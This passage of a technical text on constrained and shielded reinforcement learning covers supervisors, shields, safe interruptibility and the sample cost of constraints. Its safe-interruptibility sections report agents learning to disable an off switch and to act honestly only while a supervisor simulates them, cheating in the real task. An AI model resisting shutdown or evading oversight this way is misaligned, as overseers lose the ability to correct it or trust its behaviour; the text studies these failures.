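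### One corridor, two policies

Four cells lie in a row, surrounded by walls. The agent starts in cell 1, and the episode ends in cell 4. It can move up, right, down or left, and bumping into a wall leaves it in place. Each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting. A supervisor forbids moving right twice in a row.

Without the rule, the best plan is right, right, right, which takes 3 steps. With the rule, the agent has to do something else between moves to the right, and bumping into a wall adds the fewest steps. The plan right, up, right, up, right takes 5 steps.

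Suppose the agent keeps one entry for each cell and action, its update takes the maximum over all four actions, and the supervisor stays on throughout. As in the bottom row of the 4×4 grid, the agent can try each move right separately, here by bumping into a wall first. The update uses the entry for "right" in the next cell even when the supervisor has disabled that move, so the entries for "right" in cells 3, 2 and 1 approach −1, −2 and −3.

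"Right" now has the highest entry in every cell, although the agent has never moved right twice in a row. If the designer removes the supervisor, the agent breaks the rule on its second step.

Suppose the agent learns on the product model, so its table also records whether the last action was "right", and its update takes the maximum over enabled actions only.

| Cell | Last action | Best enabled action | Value |
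|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | not right | right | −1 |
| 3 | right | up or down | −2 |
| 2 | not right | right | −3 |
| 2 | right | up or down | −4 |
| 1 | not right | right | −5 |

Without the supervisor, this agent will keep to the 5-step plan it has learned, as long as it still chooses only among the actions that the rule enables. If it can choose any action, it may take the forbidden second right in cell 2. It has never tried that move, so if the move's entry started at zero, it is still zero, which is higher than any true value in the table. As when coverage fails, the designer must therefore either build the list of enabled actions into the policy or give the forbidden entries a very low value.

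### When the table can leave out the rule's memory

For this rule, the agent can learn the correct restricted values with one entry per cell and action. After the agent moves right from cell 2, the supervisor disables "right" in cell 3 however the agent arrived in cell 2, so the move has a single correct value, −3. One entry per cell and action is also enough for any other rule that depends only on the last action.

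The agent still needs to remember its last action to choose the next one. In cell 2 it has to bump and then move right, which a policy that always takes the same action in a cell can't do.

The smaller table fails if the rule forbids three rights in a row. Suppose the agent moves right from cell 2. If it has just bumped, this is its first right in a row, so it can move right again and finish, for a total reward of −2. If it reached cell 2 by moving right, this is its second, so it has to bump in cell 3 before it can finish, for a total reward of −3. A table with one entry for both cases settles between −2 and −3, depending on how often each case occurs.

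This error does no harm in the corridor, because the agent needs 4 steps whether it bumps in cell 2 or cell 3. But suppose moving down from cell 2 led straight to the goal with a reward of −2.6. An agent that has just moved right into cell 2 should move down, since carrying on would give a return of −3. If the two cases occur equally often, however, the shared entry for "right" is −2.5, which is higher than −2.6, so the agent carries on and gets a total return of −4 instead of −3.6.

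### Keeping the supervisor but learning the wrong values

A designer could let the agent learn the unrestricted values and leave the supervisor on. This works in the corridor with the original rule. After the first move right, the enabled action with the highest value in cell 2 is a bump, so the agent follows the 5-step plan.

| Values in the table | Supervisor on | Supervisor off |
|---|---|---|
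| Unrestricted, one entry per cell and action | 5 steps | 3 steps, breaks the rule |
| Restricted, one entry per cell and action | 5 steps | 3 steps, breaks the rule |
| Restricted, product model, enabled actions only | 5 steps | 5 steps |

The second row breaks the rule because the entry for "right" in cell 2 is −3, which is higher than the −4 for a bump. Restricted values alone therefore do not ensure that a policy follows the rule.

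In other environments, an agent with unrestricted values does badly even with the supervisor on. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the agent first chooses between two branches. The first leads to a fork with an unsafe path worth 3 points and a safe path worth 1. The second is safe and worth 2. An agent that learned unrestricted values takes the first branch because it values it at 3, but the supervisor blocks the unsafe path and the agent gets 1. If the update ignores forbidden actions, the agent values the first branch at only 1 and correctly chooses the second.

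Kalweit and colleagues found the same problem in a driving simulator, where an agent had to change lanes while obeying rules on safety, keeping right and comfort. An agent that applied the rules only when choosing actions stayed in its initial lane in all ten training runs. An agent that also applied them in its updates obeyed every rule and drove close to its desired speed.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar result for simple Q-learning agents trained to play a two-player version of the game Snake. With the shield on during testing, the agent that had trained with it won 96 of 100 games, and the agent that had trained without it won 54. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) explains that an agent trained without a shield may learn a strategy that conflicts with it, so that each intervention does more damage.

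If the supervisor is going to stay, then, there is little reason to learn the unrestricted values.

### Safe interruptibility

Researchers have also studied learning that ignores outside intervention as a way to stop agents from resisting it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person then has to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, it has a reason to stay inside. An agent might even learn to disable its off button.

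Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. Once the operator has pressed the button, the agent in state $s$ switches to an interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ with probability $\theta_t I(s)$ and otherwise follows its own policy $\pi$. Its actions then come from

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how readily an interruption starts in state $s$, and $\theta_t$ caps its probability. Both are part of the agent, and neither describes how likely the operator is to press the button.

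The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ approaching 1 for which $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its value approaches the best possible value. The agent's history includes the interruptions, but both values are calculated as if there will be no more of them, so the agent must learn to act optimally for a future without interruptions.

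Q-learning has this property in a finite MDP where every state can be reached from every other, as long as the agent keeps trying every state–action pair and its own policy becomes greedy in the limit. As in the corridor, the update takes the maximum over all actions, so the estimates do not depend on which action the interruption forces next.

SARSA lacks the property because its update uses the action the agent actually takes next. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, or move to the second state and earn 1 per step. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying 1.8. But in the second state, an operator can force an action that earns nothing. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so SARSA learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts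 it. A small change, Safe Sarsa, fixes this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the update, even when an interruption forces a different one.

The definition lets $\theta_t$ approach 1 instead of starting there, because an interruption that always takes effect in some state can prevent the agent from ever trying other actions there. In one schedule that works, an interruption fails with probability $1/\sqrt n$ on the $n$-th visit to a state. If $I(s)=1$ and the operator presses the button on every visit, about 200 of the first 10,000 attempts fail. This may be acceptable for a robot in the rain but not for one at the edge of a cliff. Chen's supervisor never fails this way. It doesn't need to when the rule satisfies the coverage condition, because every action is then available on some permitted visit.

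### The case for each aim

The unrestricted optimum is the better target when the restriction is temporary, as in Chen's example of a robot with a faulty motor drive. Once an engineer repairs the drive, an agent with the 3-step policy can use it immediately, whereas an agent with the 5-step policy keeps bumping into walls until it learns a better policy.

Ignoring the restriction also removes the agent's incentive to get round it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* extends the result for Q-learning to any change in the agent's actions, including constraints that depend on its whole policy. The paper tests four algorithms in two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then become random.

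| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| SARSA, updated with an action from its own policy | no | yes |
| SARSA, updated with the action carried out | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward | yes | no |

The algorithms that leave the switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore both kinds of interference with their actions. Ignoring interference is therefore a drawback when the interference is real damage that the agent should avoid.

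A third test shows how an agent can evade oversight. The agent can complete a task honestly for 2 points or exploit a flaw in the reward for 3. Before the real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy and, if the agent cheats in the simulation, aborts the task with a penalty of 3 points. Q-learning cheats in both settings and gets caught, which reveals the flaw to the supervisor. The evolution strategy earns more because it learns to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task.

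This argument matters most when the overseer is a person or program that the agent can mislead, and less when the restriction is a fixed rule about actions. In the corridor, the supervisor counts every "right", so the agent cannot get round it.

The restricted optimum is the better target when the reason for the rule will outlast training. If two rights in a row will always damage the robot, the 3-step policy is dangerous as soon as the supervisor fails. An agent that takes the rule into account can also plan for it. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that an agent needs to plan for scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown. The agent should not resist the shutdown, but it should arrange its work so that the shutdown does little harm. They suggest that this may require a completely different solution.

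In a small environment, the designer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of Q-learning update in advance. Both can use the same experience gathered under the restriction, so the agent can keep two tables and update both after every step. In the corridor, one table would give the 5-step policy for use before the repair, and the other would give the 3-step policy for use afterwards.

### Agents trained with a shield and run without it

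Experiments show that agents can come to depend on a shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also tested neural-network agents in Snake. The agents won by collecting all their apples first or cutting off the other snake, and lost points when they lost a game. After training, each played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one. The strict shield blocked moves with more than a 1 per cent risk of a collision within its lookahead, unless every move exceeded that risk. The permissive shield used a 50 per cent threshold.

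| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, how the agents had been trained made little difference. Without it, the agent that had never had a shield did best, probably because it had learned from its own collisions. With the strict shield, penalising blocked moves recovered less than half of the lost wins. The paper suggests that these penalties teach the agent less because they apply to moves that might lead to a collision later, rather than to the move that causes it. It concludes that the shield has to stay on after training.

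In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about removing a shield. They trained neural-network agents on six grid tasks in which the agent could not observe the full state. In two of the four conditions, the shield was active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, then either stopped at once or became gradually less likely to intervene. The table gives the average number of violations, with at most one per episode.

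| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The Snake agents stopped learning before they played without the shield, whereas the agents of Carr and colleagues kept learning after its removal and could correct their mistakes. Their tasks also gave reward so rarely that an unshielded agent often failed to learn the task. The shield helped the agent reach the goal, which gave it reward to learn from. The very low count of 27 may partly reflect episodes in which the shield was still intervening.

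Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield gradually when it is too strict and an occasional violation is unfortunate but not critical. Even with gradual removal, their agents did not become perfectly safe. Both studies support keeping the shield where a violation would be serious.

Training without a shield is not a reliable alternative. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that unshielded agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one of its environments. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* tested violation penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 and found that larger penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it.

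These results are only indirect evidence about agents that store values in a table, because a neural network estimates the value of an untried action from similar cases, while a table leaves that value where it started.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) tries to make the learned policy itself safe. The designer supplies a behaviour policy that stays within a set of safe states. It can be far from optimal but must be random enough to explore the set. The Q-learning update incorporates the behaviour policy, and an extra term keeps the final policy consistent with it. For the corridor, the set of safe states would have to come from the product model, because no cell is unsafe in itself.

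### Encouraging adherence without enforcing it

Unlike a shield, ε-retrain lets the agent break the rule and then practise where it did so. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via $\varepsilon$-Retrain*, collect "retrain areas", the parts of the state space where the agent violated a behavioural preference. Some episodes start in one of these areas and the rest start from the usual uniform distribution over states. The share that starts in the retrain areas depends on a factor ε that shrinks over time.

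The method does not disable any actions, so it offers no protection during learning. The designer must also be able to restart the agent in a chosen situation, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible or dangerous on a real machine. However, the agent does not learn to rely on a shield that might later be removed. Marzari and colleagues report better performance and faster learning over hundreds of runs on locomotion, power-network and navigation tasks. They also use formal verification, which checks a neural network mathematically over whole ranges of inputs, to measure how closely the final policy follows the preference.

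Restarts alone would not make a tabular Q-learning agent obey the rule in the corridor. They give the agent more practice in the cells where it broke the rule, but the direct route still takes 3 steps and the obedient route 5. With enough exploration, the agent still learns to move right three times. To change this, the designer would have to penalise violations as well. The direct route breaks the rule on its second and third steps, so if each step counts as 1, a penalty of more than 1 per violation would give the 5-step route the lowest total. The table would then need to record the last action, because the penalty for moving right would depend on it.

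## What restrictions cost in reward, learning time and computation

Garcelon and colleagues report that keeping reward above a baseline "does not hinder the learning ability" of their algorithms. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, conclude that learning is "inherently more difficult when we demand zero constraint violation". Both conclusions hold, because they concern different restrictions. A restriction can lower the final policy's reward, slow learning or require more computation, and a method that avoids one of these drawbacks may have another.

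### Lower final reward

Most obviously, a restriction lowers the optimum, for example from 9 to 7.29 on the small grid. No algorithm can close this gap while the rule applies. At the crossroads studied by Brorholt and colleagues, taking the safe road reduces the reward by nearly half. An agent under Chen's supervisor can learn the unrestricted optimum, but it must take 5 steps through the corridor instead of 3 until somebody removes the supervisor.

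An agent that has to estimate costs gives up a little more reward, because it must aim for a stricter limit to leave room for error. How much more depends on the safety margin $\zeta$, the distance between the cost limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves. If the agent tightens the limit by $\Delta$, it can meet the new limit by following the safest policy in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes and the restricted optimum in the rest. If rewards are never negative, it loses at most a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of the optimum's reward.

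In the earlier example with a limit of 10, the restricted optimum mixes policy A (20 points at a cost of 15) equally with policy B (10 points at a cost of 5) and earns 15 points. Tightening the limit to 9 reduces the share of A to 40 per cent and the reward to 14. With a safety margin of 5, the general bound on the loss is 3, but the actual loss is only 1 because B, the safest policy, still earns 10 points.

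### Rarer visits on the 4×4 grid

Chen's coverage condition guarantees that an agent can try every state–action pair, but it does not guarantee how often the agent will do so. Suppose an agent on the 4×4 grid picks each permitted action with equal probability. It starts in the upper left corner and has not yet tried "right" in the second cell of the top row.

Without a rule, the shortest route is right, right, with probability $\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$. Under "no two rights in a row", the supervisor disables "right" after the first move, which leaves three actions. The shortest permitted route is right, up, right, where "up" bumps into the border. Its probability is

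$$\tfrac14\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{48}.$$

The agent therefore starts an episode with this route a third as often. For the third cell of the row, the corresponding probabilities are 1/64 and 1/576, a ninefold difference.

The actual slowdown is smaller than these figures suggest, because the agent can try the same pair later in the episode. Without the rule, a random agent takes about 59 steps on average to reach the goal. To estimate how often it tries each pair over a long period, suppose the grid has no goal and the agent never stops. The table gives the share of all steps on which it tries "right" in each cell of the top row.

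| Cell in the top row | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/64 | about 1/47 |
| Second | 1/64 | 1/70 |
| Third | 1/64 | 1/105 |
| Fourth | 1/64 | 1/210 |

The rule makes the agent drift left, since it now moves right on 3 steps in 15 and left on 4. Compared with an agent without the rule, it tries "right" more often in the first cell, almost as often in the second, and less than a third as often in the fourth.

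Q-learning needs accurate entries for all the state-action pairs that matter to the policy, so the rarest of these tends to determine how long learning takes. But much of the delay comes from moving at random. An agent that headed for the pairs it had tried least could reach the pair in the second cell in three steps instead of two.

### The price of strict obedience

Vaswani and colleagues measure learning time by the number of samples an algorithm needs to find a near-optimal policy. Their algorithm can sample any state–action pair from a simulator. The constraint requires the expected total of a second reward to reach a minimum, which is equivalent to keeping a cost below a limit. Under strict feasibility, the final policy must meet this minimum, while under relaxed feasibility it may fall short by up to $\varepsilon$. In both cases, its main reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the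 best achievable under the constraint.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and discount factor $\gamma$, the total numbers of samples are at most

$$\text{relaxed: }\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad \text{strict: }\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The bound for the relaxed problem is the same as for an unconstrained MDP. For the strict problem, Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

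The strict bound is larger by a factor of $1/\big((1-\gamma)\zeta\big)^2$. This factor is 1 when the margin $\zeta$ is at its maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and halving the margin quadruples the number of samples. The table applies the formulas to 10 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted error of 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Final policy | Safety margin | Samples |
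|---|---|---|
| May miss the minimum by 1 | any | 40,000 |
| Must reach the minimum | 10, the widest possible | 40,000 |
| Must reach the minimum | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Must reach the minimum | 1 | 4,000,000 |

The margin matters because a small error in estimating the constraint value can lead to a large loss of reward. If an algorithm underestimates the best policy's constraint value by $\varepsilon'$, it may reject that policy, and correcting for the error can reduce the reward by up to $\varepsilon'/\big((1-\gamma)\zeta\big)$. In the example, with a margin of 1, an error of 0.1 can reduce the reward by 1. The algorithm therefore has to estimate the constraint value ten times as precisely as the reward, which takes a hundred times as many samples.

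The lower-bound proof uses a family of environments that are identical except for the probability of staying in one state after one action. An algorithm has to sample every such state-action pair often enough to find out which environment it is in. These environments are a worst case, and many others may be easier. The theorem applies only when the discount factor is close to 1 and the permitted error is small.

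Later work finds the same dependence on the margin in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* removes the simulator, so the agent has to reach each state by acting. For episodes of $H$ steps, the agent needs $\tilde O(SAH^3/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes under relaxed feasibility and $\tilde O(SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2))$ under strict feasibility. For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited run, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also has a factor of $1/\zeta^2$ in its strict-feasibility bound. With several constraints, the relevant margin is the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy all the constraints at once. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that this margin is hard to estimate in practice, but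 that an underestimate also works, though it requires more samples.

"Strict" in all these results describes the final policy. The online algorithm measures violations during learning by a signed sum, in which episodes under the limit offset episodes over it, so it may break the limit many times before it returns a policy that obeys it. The cost of obeying the limit in every episode is less certain. Kitamura and colleagues note that all the earlier regret bounds they cite for safe learning contain a factor of one over the margin. They suspect that this factor is unavoidable but leave a formal lower bound to future work. If regret does grow as $\sqrt K/\zeta$ over $K$ episodes, halving the margin $\zeta$ quadruples the number of episodes needed for a given average loss, as in the strict bound above.

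### Why a reward floor can be cheaper

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the earliest lower bound for a performance floor. It studies a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Its example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any time.

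Let the current version earn $\mu_0$ per round on average, and suppose there are $K$ alternatives and $n$ rounds. If the total expected reward must be at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the current version would earn, the worst-case regret is at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{(16e+8)\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \sqrt{\frac{Kn}{16e+8}}\right\}.$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718. The right-hand term is the reward ordinarily lost in finding the best option, and the left-hand term is the reward lost because of the floor. The theorem holds when there are enough rounds and $\mu_0$ is not too close to 0 or 1.

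A tight floor has a large effect at the start of learning, but the effect becomes negligible in the long run. With ten alternatives, a current version that earns 0.5, and a company that tolerates a loss of 1 per cent, the floor's term is about 39 however long learning lasts. The ordinary term is about 20 after 2,000 rounds, overtakes the floor's term after about 7,800, and reaches 441 after a million.

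An algorithm's regret can easily exceed this minimum. Wu and colleagues describe a simple method that first builds up enough surplus reward to cover all the losses from later exploration. This multiplies the regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 with a tolerance of 10 per cent and $\mu_0=0.5$. Their own algorithm explores whenever its surplus allows, which adds only about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to the regret, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with five options and a 10 per cent tolerance, this algorithm eventually did nearly as well as an unrestricted one.

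Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, extend the lower bound to MDPs. Their argument calculates how much reward an agent must save before it can explore. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference in expected reward per episode between the best policy and the baseline, and let $\mu_0$ now be the baseline's expected reward per episode. Suppose that any learner loses at least $\xi\sqrt t$ in $t$ episodes of exploration. Compared with the floor, it falls behind by at least

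$$\xi\sqrt t-(\Delta_0+\alpha\mu_0)\,t.$$

This shortfall first grows and then shrinks, because the agent's policies improve. Its largest value is $\xi^2/\big(4(\Delta_0+\alpha\mu_0)\big)$. The agent has to save this amount by running the baseline, and each baseline episode saves $\alpha\mu_0$ but costs $\Delta_0$ in regret. The total cost of the floor is therefore at least

$$\frac{\xi^2\Delta_0}{4\,\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}.$$

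For an MDP with episodes of $H$ steps, $\xi^2$ is of order $H^3SA$. Under the formula, the floor also causes little loss of reward when the baseline is good. If the tolerance $\alpha\mu_0$ is 1 point per episode, the loss is about nine times as large with a baseline 5 points below the optimum as with one 0.1 points below.

These lower bounds all concern a floor on total reward. For a floor on every episode, *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* proposes StepMix, an algorithm that mixes the baseline with a more adventurous policy at each step. Its regret is at most of order

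$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+\frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa^2},$$

where $K$ is now the number of episodes and $\kappa$ is how far an episode's expected reward may fall below the baseline's. The square-root term is the same as without any floor.

The paper describes the additional term as within a small constant factor of the lower bound, but this factor is $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$, which can be large. It is 6 when the tolerance is 1 and the baseline is 5 points below the optimum. With those values, 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the additional term is the larger part of the bound for the first 8 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

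The difference between the two kinds of restriction seems to come from where the best policy lies. The unrestricted optimum always meets the floor, so the floor no longer restricts the agent once it has learned a good policy. Under a cost limit, the best policy often lies right at the limit, so the agent has to keep estimating costs very precisely, however good its policy is.

### Restrictions that speed up learning

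A restriction can also save time by removing useless actions. On the 4×4 grid, the goal is in the lower right corner, so an agent that starts in the upper left never needs to move up or left. Banning both moves reduces a random agent's average time to the goal from about 59 steps to about 8. The ban fails Chen's coverage test, since the agent never tries half the state–action pairs, but the agent can still take a shortest route to the goal. If a wall forced every route to include a move up or left, the same ban would make the goal unreachable.

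Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2021), in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this danger by letting an expert propose several restrictions, any of which may be wrong. Their algorithm, CSRL, creates a separate learner for each restriction and can include one with no restriction. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the learner with the highest average return so far plus a bonus for having had few trials.
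2. Let it act for one episode, and share the data with the other learners.
3. Discard it if its value estimates have stopped changing, another learner earns more on average, and a less restricted learner remains.

The last condition limits the damage if CSRL discards a learner by mistake, because every policy available to that learner is still available to another one. The unrestricted learner can never meet this condition, so CSRL never discards that learner. Mu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, at least one learner whose restriction permits the best policy is used more often than any learner whose restriction excludes it. The proof assumes that all the learners converge and that those whose restrictions permit the best policy find it.

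CSRL learned a good policy faster than the methods it was compared with in all four test environments. These were movie recommendations, the order of exercises in a tutoring system, HIV treatment and a lunar-landing game. The first three used simulators based on real data. In the recommendation task, which had 5 film genres and 625 states, the restrictions required a certain variety among recent films. One possible restriction for the tutoring system was to give students only problems with at most one new skill.

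These experiments support the claim that expert advice can speed up learning, but CSRL does not force the agent to follow that advice. It may switch at any time to a less restricted learner, including the unrestricted one, so it suits rules meant to save time but not rules meant to prevent damage.

The doctoral thesis *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning without Sacrificing Optimality by Constraining Exploration* (2012) derives its restrictions from tasks the agent has already solved. It gives sufficient conditions for this knowledge to make learning more efficient, and identifies conditions under which it may hinder learning. Its stated aim is to minimise the loss of optimality, which allows some loss despite the title.

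A restriction's effect on learning speed depends mainly on what it removes. It speeds up learning when the forbidden actions are unnecessary for a good policy and the agent can still reach everything else easily. This probably explains why the shielded drone of Könighofer and colleagues learned faster. A restriction slows learning when it lengthens the routes to useful actions, as on the right-hand side of the 4×4 grid, or when the final policy must meet a limit exactly and the margin is small. Both effects can occur together. Removing half of all actions halves the number of state–action pairs in the sample bounds, but if it also halves the safety margin, the strict bound still doubles.

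### Computing costs

Rules about sequences add memory to the model. Ten rules that need two memory states each can turn a grid of 16 cells into a product model with $16\times2^{10}=16{,}384$ states. Chen's supervisor can track each rule separately while the agent acts, so it needs only ten small updates per step. The full product is needed to test coverage and to learn the restricted optimum. Learning that optimum increases the table of Q-values from 64 entries to as many as 65,536, which slows learning. If the reward does not depend on the rules' memory, the agent can reduce this delay by using each move to update the entries for every memory state that permits it.

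A classical shield requires the designer to solve a safety game before training. The simplest method repeatedly checks every remaining state, which can take many rounds. In a row of 1,000 icy cells next to a pit, each round removes only one cell, so the computation needs over a million checks. The backward method of Könighofer and colleagues examines each transition only once, which takes about 3,000 checks in this example. The larger problem is the number of states, which exceeds a billion in a model of 30 components that can each be on or off. Once the computation is finished, the shield only has to look up the permitted actions.

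Methods for cost limits usually need computation during learning too. If the transition probabilities are known, the linear programme for 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has 8,000 unknowns. OptCMDP also has to choose the transition probabilities, so the programme it solves before every episode has about 800,000. Tighter confidence intervals would reduce the number of samples needed, but the StepMix paper points out that they make the programme nonlinear. The width of such an interval depends on the values of later states, which depend on the policy being computed. StepMix avoids the programme by computing an optimistic policy backwards from the last step and mixing it with the baseline.

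The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary MDPs and adjusts the weight on the constraint after solving each one. For strict feasibility, it solves on the order of $1/\big((1-\gamma)^6\zeta^4\varepsilon^2\big)$ MDPs, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\zeta$ is the margin and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the margin therefore multiplies the number of MDPs by 16, while the number of samples only quadruples. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\zeta = \varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives a million MDPs, compared with 10,000 for relaxed feasibility.

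The online version runs a similar series of calculations before each episode, but it changes its model only when the number of visits to some state–action pair at some step doubles. Until then, a program can reuse the previous policy. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, the model changes at most about 16,000 times.

In methods that expand a set of safe states, updating the estimates takes the most computation. The time per update grows with the cube of the number of measurements for a Gaussian process, but stays constant for CoLSafe-MDP's estimator. CoLSafe-MDP still has to update its sets of safe states, which takes longer on a larger grid.

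| Method | Computing before learning | Computing during learning | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's supervisor | Search of the product model, to test coverage | One update per rule and step | Number of rules |
| Classical shield | One safety game | One lookup per step | Components in the model |
| OptCMDP | None | One linear programme per episode | Square of the number of states |
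| Vaswani and colleagues | None | A series of ordinary MDPs, after sampling | Small safety margin |
| Safe sets with Gaussian processes | None | Cubic-time updates | Number of measurements |
| CoLSafe-MDP | None | Constant-time updates of the estimates | Number of states |

Murali and colleagues acknowledge that CoLSafe-MDP updates faster but is less sample-efficient, because it expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations. This trade-off suits a rover that has a slow processor but can take measurements easily. If each measurement requires a long drive, the ten seconds of computing that CoLSafe-MDP saved in its first phase on the Martian terrain may matter less.
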